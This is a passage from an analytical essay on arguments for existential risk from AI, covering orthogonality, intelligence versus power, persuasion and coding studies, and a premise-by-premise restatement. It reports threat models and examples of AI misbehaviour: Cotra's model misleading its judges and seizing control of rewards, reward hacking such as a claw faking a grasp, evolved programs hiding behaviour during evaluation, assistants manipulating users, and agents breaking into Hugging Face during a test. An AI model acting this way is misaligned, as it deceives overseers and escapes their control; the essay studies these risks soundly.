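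People do seem to change their goals, and Häggström thinks this is partly because they don't know what they want. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests comparing a machine's final goal to basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers complicate this comparison, though they may still feel the drive to eat. In the case of the adult who lets the child win, a simpler explanation may be that he already cared about the child before the game began. When he reflected, he weighed winning against something else he valued, whereas the maximiser values only paperclips. A machine with several conflicting goals might change much more on reflection, and Müller and Cannon's comparison with people would suit it better.

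*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges Häggström's mechanism by arguing that an agent that abandons its goal is not failing to do what achieving that goal requires, because it no longer has the goal. If this is right, a perfectly rational maximiser could stop caring about paperclips. But the argument gives the maximiser no reason to care about people, and Müller and Cannon need some such reason if reflection is to make it safe.

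### What moral facts would change

Müller and Cannon consider a defence of the orthogonality thesis that denies moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. According to this defence, no goal is really better than any other, so a machine that reflects on its goals has nothing to discover. Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who uses the argument for existential risk has stated or justified this assumption. Häggström suspects that Müller and Cannon are relying on the opposite assumption, that there are moral truths for the machine to find.

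He argues that the existence of moral truths would not be enough. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls these three conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that, if all three hold, most of his case for the paperclip maximiser collapses.

The condition about action is a form of moral internalism, the view that there is a necessary connection between judging that one ought to do something and being motivated to do it. Dung argues that even a strong version would not protect anyone. A professor of ethics might give excellent answers to moral questions and be completely unmoved by them. A strong internalist would say that the professor does not sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong and is only using the words. The internalist would have to say the same of a superintelligence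 that explained why killing is wrong and kept turning people into paperclips. One could add that such a machine lacks moral knowledge and is therefore not fully intelligent, but that would not make it less dangerous.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards moral internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller. A respectable minority may still hold both views, which is a reason to take the combination seriously but not to rely on it for safety.

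A machine that obeyed the moral truth might not spare people either. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only good. If that were true, a machine acting on it would have reason to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and other animals. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

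Häggström also reports a middle possibility, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis. Machines that reflect might settle on one of several stable goals, depending on the goals they started with. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's final goal, but they could still try to give it a starting goal close to a good stable one.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept moral realism. In a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate any fully rational agent who understands them. He keeps the thesis by using "intelligence" to mean only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong writes that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word.

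His substitute is a good test of the charge. No word changes meaning if we say that an extremely efficient problem-solver is a realistic prospect and could escape human control, and that an extremely efficient problem-solver could have any goal. Both claims might be false, but they are about the same machine. The charge of equivocation therefore fails against a careful statement of the argument, though it still holds against anyone who establishes the machine's power by imagining a much wiser person and then imagines this person killing everyone to make paperclips.

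*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that restricting intelligence to skill with means is a choice that reflects values, and that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as intelligence too. Developers could then aim for machines that disagree with people about final goals, whereas today's approach favours machines that can't question such goals. This is a proposal about what to build, and a developer who ignored it could still build a machine that can't question them. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) raises the related doubt that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor way to identify the systems that would threaten humanity.

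### Possible goals and likely goals

In its weak form, the orthogonality thesis says that great intelligence could go with almost any goal. The two could still be related in practice. A factory can paint any car any colour, for example, but fast cars may be red more often because the people who buy them prefer red. Armstrong defends a weak claim in the published version of *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Tarsney's version is also weak, since it says that making a system very intelligent does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. The strong form says that the highly intelligent machines people actually build are likely to have harmful goals.

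The weak form is enough to refute someone who thinks that a superintelligence would have to be good. Whether it is enough for the danger argument depends on what "risk" means in the conclusion. Häggström counts any probability above zero as a risk, so he can doubt the Moral Realism Tall Order, admit that it might be true, and still accept the conclusion. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a one in four chance of being true would put the overall risk at 6%.

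But the weak thesis does not support the 8% figure. Häggström says that he does not mean a tiny probability. His own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is around 10%, which he defends at length in a separate book. An argument for a risk of that size needs some version of the strong claim. The argument must show that harmful goals are likely enough to matter if people could not stop the machine, but not that they are almost certain. Anyone who goes from "it could have any goal" to "we should expect a harmful one" does equivocate, but on "could" rather than "intelligence".

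Some critics expect intelligence and good values to develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning what matters morally and learning about the world depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, a superintelligence without moral abilities would be possible but unusual. In a shorter account of his article, Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Many of those scientists were Jewish and in danger themselves, so this is weak evidence that their intelligence made the difference. Dung's main reply is that a machine could be excellent at ethics without caring about it, because moral ability is not the same as moral motivation.

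*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This is a fair point about organisms, but those values need not favour others, as a fox's values don't favour the hen. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the same is true of machines. It denies that intelligence is a neutral tool that can serve any goal, since competition would favour agents with some goals over others, but it grants that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it.

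Thorstad gives a more reassuring argument. As systems become more capable and are trained in a wider range of situations, he expects them to misread their instructions less often and less badly. He also sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions so poorly that its developers would have to give it a crude goal and hope for the best. He accepts that some errors will escape detection, and that a machine with bad goals might have reason to hide them. His argument is strongest when a bad goal comes from misunderstanding, and weaker when the machine understands what people meant but training has given it a different goal.

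The most recent exchanges did not settle the disagreement over likelihood. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had not substantiated their warning of destructive conflict between humanity and very powerful AI. In reply, they again argued that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones, and called the record of existing alignment techniques uninspiring. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that even if a superintelligence could have any goal, Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence needs but lacks an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

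As evidence, Dung notes that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system good at earning almost any reward they choose, even a silly one. Programs that play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. They did not start playing it properly as they got better at earning points.

He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever its reward. If only certain rewards produce such broad ability, the goals a superintelligence could acquire by learning from rewards would also be limited. That would make people safer only if those rewards favoured their welfare. A reward for completing whatever task a customer sets might produce very broad ability without favouring people's welfare.

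## From intelligence to power

A machine with broad ability and a harmful goal is dangerous only if it can get its way. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance. That resistance can come from people, such as a guard who refuses to open a gate, or from things, such as an illness that no known drug cures. The naive argument depends on the assumption that an intelligent machine will have this power. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes an extreme version of this assumption from Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and helped devise the formula for universal intelligence. He believed that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power".

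Legg's formula doesn't imply that an intelligent agent is powerful. It defines intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, which resembles power, but it adds up an agent's results over a huge range of environments, while power depends on the agent's position in one of them. A prime minister jailed in a coup is as intelligent as she was the day before, but she can no longer order a road closed.

Bostrom tries to connect intelligence to power through "cognitive superpowers", such as skill at strategy or hacking, which might give a machine a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. A 2024 Quillette article compares this to the position of the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The comparison illustrates such a lead, but the United States had its lead because it had the bombs, not because Americans were more intelligent than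 everyone else.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. A machine that finds a cure gains power over a disease, and nobody is worse off. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, therefore asks what would have to be true for humanity to lose power when AI gains it. The naive argument is incomplete without an answer to this question, because its conclusion is about power over people.

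### The chimpanzee comparison

People usually support the assumption by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and have powers chimpanzees can't imagine, so something more intelligent than humans would have powers humans can't imagine. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, objects in his web book *Better without AI* that the dates don't fit. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which he attributes to cultural evolution. He also thinks greater innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the leap in human power since the industrial revolution.

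Chapman somewhat overstates the case, since people had fire and spears, and had reached Australia, long before those few thousand years. But most of the growth in human power did come late, with technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also treats technology as the source of ever more power to improve or damage the world.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same point by comparing two people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. He can do this because of the intelligence of many people who lived between Alice's time and his, and because banks, shops and messages let strangers work together.

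The capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Bob's daughter will learn to manage his bank account, but a chimpanzee brought up in the same house never will. This difference explains why chimpanzees have no industry. However, Alice had the same capacity as Bob's daughter and still spent the day fetching water. Human intelligence was probably necessary for human power, but people also needed a great deal of time and many others to learn from and trade with.

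A machine might not have to wait as long, because it can start with what people have already written down. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so Chapman's history could make machines look more formidable. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Some knowledge exists only in habits, or in factory equipment that its owners could not explain. Bob benefits from banks because they accept him as a customer, but they might not accept a machine.

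The chimpanzee comparison is also between two species, whereas the naive argument usually compares one machine with a species. According to AI Impacts, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Adding one machine somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would not have cut the work to an afternoon, but adding a very large number of them might have.

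### Rao's ceiling

Steven Byrnes had told Rao that needing a body would not make machines safe. He also expected engineers to build machines that think as well as von Neumann but a hundred times faster, and that can make billions of copies of themselves. Rao answered, "Computation is a powerful force, but reality is more powerful." He thinks an agent's effectiveness levels off as its computing power grows, and that people are already close to the point where this happens, which may be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter. A year earlier, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) had pointed to the sad or unimpressive lives of many people with record IQs as a sign that intelligence has diminishing returns.

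Intelligence plausibly has diminishing returns, but people may still be far from the ceiling. AI Impacts reports a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. As a toy example, suppose an agent's success rate at difficult projects is *C*/(*C* + *k*), where *C* is its computing power measured in human brains and *k* represents how hard the projects are. If *k* is 1, a person succeeds half the time, and a machine with a hundred times the computing power succeeds 99% of the time. If *k* is 19, the person succeeds 5% of the time and the machine 84%. Returns diminish in both cases, but the machine succeeds about twice as often as the person on the easier projects and nearly seventeen times as often on the harder ones.

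Rao therefore needs evidence about where people are on the curve. Evolution provides little, because a bigger brain means an animal needs more food and has a harder birth, and neither limit applies to a data centre. People's position on the curve probably differs from task to task. AI Impacts notes that no machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and that chaos may prevent any machine from forecasting the weather much further ahead than people can. In mental arithmetic, however, there turned out to be enormous room to improve on people. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable, much as a farmer who can't forecast rain digs a pond.

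Even a small advantage can decide a contest, because the result depends on who is better. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that the best players of competitive games are far ahead of everyone else because they make very few mistakes that an opponent could exploit. Even if there were a ceiling on AI's absolute performance, people could still keep losing to it. But people could also use AI to help them compete. AI Impacts imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trial outcomes much the same as before.

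### Copies, speed and coordination

One reader told Rao that he was underestimating speed, single-mindedness and the ability to coordinate with perfect replicas. In this reader's view, ordinary people fail to take over the US government mainly because they can't organise it without getting arrested, and greater intelligence would not solve that. A program, however, could fork, or make a running copy of itself. The reader suggested that such copies could encrypt the hard disks of most of the world's computers, using only the skills that hackers already have, applied faster. A comment under *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the AI Impacts essay, likewise lists speed, replication and coherence as the strengths of a machine just above the human level.

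Speed, easy copying and uniform behavior are advantages of software. Anyone can copy a payroll program in seconds, it works faster than any clerk, and all the copies follow the same rules. A superintelligence in a single living brain could not be copied this way. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread between computers and encrypted files on more than 200,000 of them within days, although it could neither plan nor learn. It largely stopped after a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. WannaCry's speed and numbers did not come from intelligence, but intelligence would add to the danger, because a more intelligent program might have found a way around this obstacle.

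Coordination between copies may also be less perfect than Rao's critic suggests. If a robot's goal is to get its own battery charged, two copies of it will compete for the same charger. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. And they need computers to run on. The reader's scenario starts with somebody giving the attacker access to a company's cloud account, which is already considerable power. Rao had a point when he complained that too much of the argument depends on the phrase "instant self-replication".

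The reply still weakens the naive argument, but it makes the conclusion more worrying. If machines with the skills of a human expert could do catastrophic harm because they are fast and numerous, they would not have to be far more intelligent than people, and anyone who waited for superintelligence before taking precautions would wait too long. A defender could keep the original wording by counting speed and numbers as intelligence, as definitions based on efficiency partly do. But then a million fast clerks would count as a superintelligence, and the gorilla and chimpanzee comparisons, which are about better minds, would no longer support the argument.

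### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is one form of power over people that researchers can measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

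| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

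The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

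This result supports the reader who told Rao that speed matters. At human speed, the AI was as persuasive as very well-prepared experts, and its advantage over them came from how much it could write. Skill still mattered, because a fast typist who knew nothing about the topic could not supply 37 relevant claims.

The fourth experiment tested actions. An AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither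 the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

The experiments show that an AI can use verbal skill to change what someone does, at least when the stakes are low and the person has agreed to read its messages. Outside a paid study, a persuader must reach its audience, and companies control access to most of the places where people chat. The people who deploy the AI also choose what it argues for, so they may be the ones with the power. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that "humanity" is about to be handed "almost unimaginable power", which is different from saying that a machine will have it. Chapman concludes that concentrated power is the thing to fear, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power.

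### Seventeen times the code

Software development involves more steps between ability and effect than a chat does. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and compared how their output changed. At that earlier date, most people could not yet have been using such tools privately.

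With all the generations of tools in the study, developers wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total use of new apps did not. The study covers mostly public code and tools that developers adopted up to December 2025, so it may not describe work inside companies or newer tools.

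Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Theta (θ) measures how much the stage depends on what it receives. If θ is 0.5, adding 1% more code raises output by about 0.5%. Sigma (σ) measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The study's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes rho (ρ) equal to −3. With these values, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is roughly the limit no matter how much code is added.

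The curve levels off, as Rao said it would, but for a different reason. People still have to review the code and decide whether to release it, and their hours are limited. If AI took over those tasks too, the ceiling would rise, and the model has no ceiling if AI takes over every stage completely. In this case, much of the "reality" that holds back computation is people's working time.

In the persuasion study, the AI needed only one person to read a message and make a choice, so its ability had an immediate effect. In software, each human stage reduced the effect of the previous one. A machine's power therefore depends both on how well it performs its own steps and on how many steps it needs people to take.

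### Which bottlenecks intelligence could remove

A more intelligent researcher needs fewer experiments, because she chooses more informative ones and rejects bad ideas sooner. But she still has to wait two years to learn whether a drug prevents relapses for that long. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI cites this as an example of overestimating what intelligence can do by itself. Even if Yudkowsky is right, somebody would still have to measure something on which general relativity and Newton's theory disagree, such as how far the sun bends starlight, to learn that general relativity is more accurate. A video of an apple doesn't contain that measurement. AI Impacts guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human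 performance, but suggests that if there were little, science might have a brief golden age and then stay very fast only in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck, which would not include medicine.

Intelligence can improve physical production by finding designs that need fewer parts or by keeping machines from standing idle. But it can't make concrete harden instantly, and a new factory needs equipment that other factories have to make first. Rao's critic thinks that a sufficiently capable machine could avoid the need for factories by using disease, which spreads without them. Most of the work would then move to a laboratory, where the machine would still need experiments and somebody's cooperation. Forecasters disagree about how much delay such limits will cause. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* rejects both the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly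 and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

Limits on a machine's permissions are easier to remove. A machine without a password or a budget could try to steal one or persuade somebody to hand it over, and the experiments on persuasion make the second possibility more credible. People can refuse or revoke permissions, but they have commercial reasons to grant them. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous coding tools, because those tools cannot release software directly. Their developers designed them that way and could change it. Demirer told Eastwood that AI could clear many of the remaining bottlenecks, provided the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A company that finds human review too slow can let its coding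 tool publish without it, which gives the tool more power without making it more intelligent.

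## The argument restated without words for minds

Much of the case against the naive argument is about words, so people who worry about AI can reply that no serious researcher argues that way. Rao partly anticipated this reply. He wrote that he was mainly discussing informal talk, which he estimated was about 90% of the popular discussion of AI, and he allowed that people who fear AI hold a variety of positions. His eight steps may fairly describe informal talk. But in the last step he also dismisses "alignment" as a nonsense problem, and researchers in that field had published their reasons for concern. He still wrote of the "so-called" alignment problem when he answered Byrnes. Whether he attacked a straw man depends on how those researchers argue.

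### What alignment researchers wrote

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* a month before Rao's essay. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer, and finally to earn rewards on a wide range of tasks. Many of the rewards depend on human judges, who make systematic mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. A model with enough information about its judges would score best by always looking safe and by misleading them whenever that raised its score. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra argues that by then, seizing permanent control of the rewards would be a better strategy than pleasing people.

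She thinks a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies keep training the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce models that could defeat humanity, and companies take only the most obvious precautions. She assumed companies would be reckless to show what precautions would have to prevent, not because she believed they would be.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, connect a similar argument to experiments. They use "policy" to mean the trained rule by which a system chooses its actions. They say a policy has a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. They use "situational awareness" to mean the use of information about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. They point out that behavioural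 tests can detect this, and warn readers not to confuse it with awareness in philosophy or psychology.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains steering as carrying out the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that excellent predictors will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check predictions against, but excellent steerers need not, just as two excellent drivers may be going to different cities. This makes the main point of the orthogonality thesis without using the word "intelligence".

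None of these writers starts from experience or infers intelligence from a count of parameters or moves, so much of Rao's list does not describe them. They do skip the question of experience, because their argument does not depend on the answer. They rely on trends to different degrees. Ngo and colleagues take rapid progress as a sign that AGI may arrive within years or decades, while Cotra assumes that training will produce a powerful enough model.

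Ngo and colleagues come closest to Rao's list when they connect ability with goals. Rao accuses believers of assuming that other mental traits grow along with intelligence. Ngo and colleagues do expect systems to plan more extensively towards goals as they improve, but they give a cause. Planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks, so they expect developers to choose designs that allow it and training to strengthen it. They may be wrong, but this is a claim about training that researchers can test.

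Writers still fall back on mental language. Cotra puts "knows" and "motivated" in quotation marks, but she gives her model a human name and compares it to a junior lawyer who is well aware that drinking with colleagues affects promotion. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host described the worry as about "things that have minds" but may lack good intentions. Soares agreed that this was the gist and spoke of AIs with "weird alien drives". Such language is also common among researchers in general, and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* presents evidence from hundreds of thousands of articles that it is becoming more common.

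Like Rao's list, all of them end by predicting how powerful machines would behave and treating the result as a special danger. They base the prediction mainly on how developers train the machines. Rao's list therefore roughly matches how people make the argument in public, sometimes even its best-known advocates, but it is a straw man when used to dismiss those advocates' written case.

### Replacing the disputed words

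The written case needs no words for minds. In the table below, a system's target is whatever outcome its actions reliably make more likely. The last column gives evidence that would count against using each phrase.

| Usual phrase | Replacement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "wants X" | selects actions that make X more likely across varied obstacles | it gives up as soon as its usual method fails |
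| "deceives people" | leads people to false beliefs where this makes its target more likely | it misleads people just as often when nothing is at stake |
| "knows X" | uses the information X to choose actions in many situations, without a reminder | it recites X but acts as if X were false |
| "is more intelligent" | predicts more accurately and reaches more kinds of target in more situations | it improves only on tasks that resemble its training |

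Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, a program that shows what "wants" can amount to in a machine. It has three learned parts. One estimates the current state of its surroundings, another predicts how an action will change that state, and a reward model predicts the reward each state will bring. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward, and uses the results to find better sequences.

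Better prediction does not necessarily give the same design a better target. Suppose a packing robot's reward model counts a box as packed whenever the lid is shut. If engineers improve only the part that predicts the effects of actions, the robot will find faster ways to shut the lids of empty boxes. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that when the reward model is systematically wrong, better prediction can make the program better at producing the wrong outcome.

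The word "deceives" is harder to replace. In one experiment, people watched a camera picture and rewarded a program for grabbing a ball with a claw. The program learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. Nothing suggests that the program represented anyone's beliefs. A researcher could test how well the table's phrase fits by moving the camera. The phrase would fit better if the claw moved into the new line of sight than if the program had learned only one position that happened to work. Ngo and colleagues also mention digital organisms, computer programs that evolve by copying themselves. Some evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stop behaviour the researchers did not want, and resume it afterwards.

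As evidence on the word "knows", Cotra observed that GPT-3 could state that it was a language model from OpenAI but could not consistently predict text about its own design and training. Ngo and colleagues later asked GPT-4 a set of questions on such subjects, and it answered 85% correctly. They worry about a model that can use this information without being reminded of it, which is a greater ability than answering questions about itself.

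These replacements leave out blame, which an argument about danger doesn't need. People who call someone a deceiver usually mean that he has done wrong, but nothing in the table implies that a machine can do wrong.

### The argument in five premises

With these replacements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build systems that select actions to make a target more likely across varied obstacles, and that outperform people at most important work. This is an empirical premise.
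2. Training does not reliably determine which target a system ends up with. This is also empirical, though it has a conceptual basis, because the same behaviour in training can fit more than one target.
3. Some of the targets that training could produce conflict with human control. This is mainly conceptual, since it follows for any target that people would try to stop the system from reaching. How common such targets are is an empirical matter.
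4. The systems will have the means to prevail over people who resist them. This is empirical.
5. People will correct the problem too late. This is empirical too.

The conclusion is that people will permanently lose control to such systems. The premises don't establish this, because a system that could have had a dangerous target may have a harmless one. A defender also has to claim that training is likely enough to produce a conflicting target in at least one system with sufficient means.

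Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, listed the gaps she saw in a similar argument. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely. Her objections concern all five premises, and the other writers supply material for replies.

Grace doubts that people want to buy the kind of system the argument depends on. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever most increases its target, would often have reason to control anything that gave it leverage. But no physical machine could be one, because the calculations are too hard. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot would keep the house tidy but would never look for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer it, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules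 to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

This objection was stronger when Grace wrote it in 2022. A robot made of rules does well in situations that somebody foresaw, but much valuable work consists of dealing with unexpected ones. Developers have since sold agents that revise their plans for hours. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, found a route that a fixed list of household rules would never include. Grace is still right that persistence comes in degrees, and that an agent can be persistent enough to be useful without trying to control everything.

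**Fixing the target.** Grace objects that a trained system's target may be close enough to what people want. People disagree about what is good, and a machine whose target fell within the range of their disagreements might rule no worse than a stranger would. She also doubts that training would leave out something essential, since programs trained on photographs almost never draw a face without a nose. If a machine learned human values as well as these programs learn faces, it might act on Grace's values better than she does.

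The comparison leaves out what a powerful planner would do with the values it had learned. A program that draws faces only has to produce typical ones, but a planner searches for whatever scores highest by its learned standard, which may be a case where the standard is wrong. Ngo and colleagues report that language models trained on human feedback often found such cases, producing text that scored very high on the learned reward function but that people rated badly.

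A small error can also matter more when there are many options to choose from. In one example, a system has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its standard of honesty differs slightly from the human one, a wide enough search for profitable schemes will probably turn up some that meet its standard but that people would call dishonest. But this doesn't show that the errors would be catastrophic. Grace allows that they could be catastrophic if a system only pretended to have the target its developers intended, because its real target could then be almost anything.

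Soares, a guest on Clearer Thinking, argues that a model would look helpful in training whether it had the intended target or a slightly different one, so we can't tell from its helpfulness today which it has. He compares this to early humans, who ate well because they liked sweet and fatty food. Nobody could have told from their diet whether they cared about health or taste. The difference became obvious only when people could make biscuits.

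Soares is right about situations like those in training. But helpful behaviour in very different situations, especially ones where a slightly wrong target would lead to something else, would be evidence for the intended target. Similarly, the spread of birth control is evidence that people do not aim simply to reproduce. Soares treats models' odd failures, such as encouraging users who are losing touch with reality, as evidence of a wrong target, so he can't ignore successes where a wrong target would have made failure likely.

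**Conflict with human control.** Grace uses her own wish for romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help, but it would be so difficult and expensive that she does not consider it. She suspects that most machines' targets would be similar. A program that tries to increase Amazon's market share might sell people far too many things without murder ever being the best way to do it. Many targets are also short-term. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not leave the board to build a fortune.

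Ngo and colleagues expect some targets to extend much further. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A target learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer and more ambitious ones, and developers may train systems directly on long-running work, such as running an organisation. A target can conflict with human control even if meeting it doesn't require anything like ruling the world. A system that only has to finish its project could be more likely to finish if one manager never saw one report. Such conflicts could be common and still do limited harm, so the argument needs evidence about how large they become.

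**Having the means.** Grace points out that an AI agent would compete against people who also have AI tools. In 2015, an agent that made pictures would have been far faster than any artist, but by late 2022 it might have been hardly faster than an artist with an image generator. The agent would save time on quick tasks, as mental arithmetic does in a supermarket, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the time to fetch a calculator. She adds that people may refuse to give important work to systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

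The tools help only if people stay involved, and the experiments on persuasion and software showed how much waiting for people can slow a process. Ngo and colleagues describe one way a system could gain the means without winning a contest. A personal assistant could play on its users' emotions and give them biased information while they delegate increasingly important decisions to it, until it effectively controls a large company. Distrust would prevent this only if the system seemed untrustworthy, and in Cotra's story, Alex passes every safety test its developers can devise.

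Grace sees no strong reason to expect AI to improve very suddenly around the human level. Technology already helps to improve technology, and this feedback has not caused an explosion. If machines gained influence over decades, people would have plenty of practice at dealing with their attempts to gain power. Cotra answers that developers who catch a model trying to seize control would probably penalise the attempt, which could train the model to wait for a better opportunity. Whether ordinary engineering could detect and correct such a model in time is a separate dispute.

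### Carlsmith's six numbers

In a report he made public in April 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise of an argument of this kind was to be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones were. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

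| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
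| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
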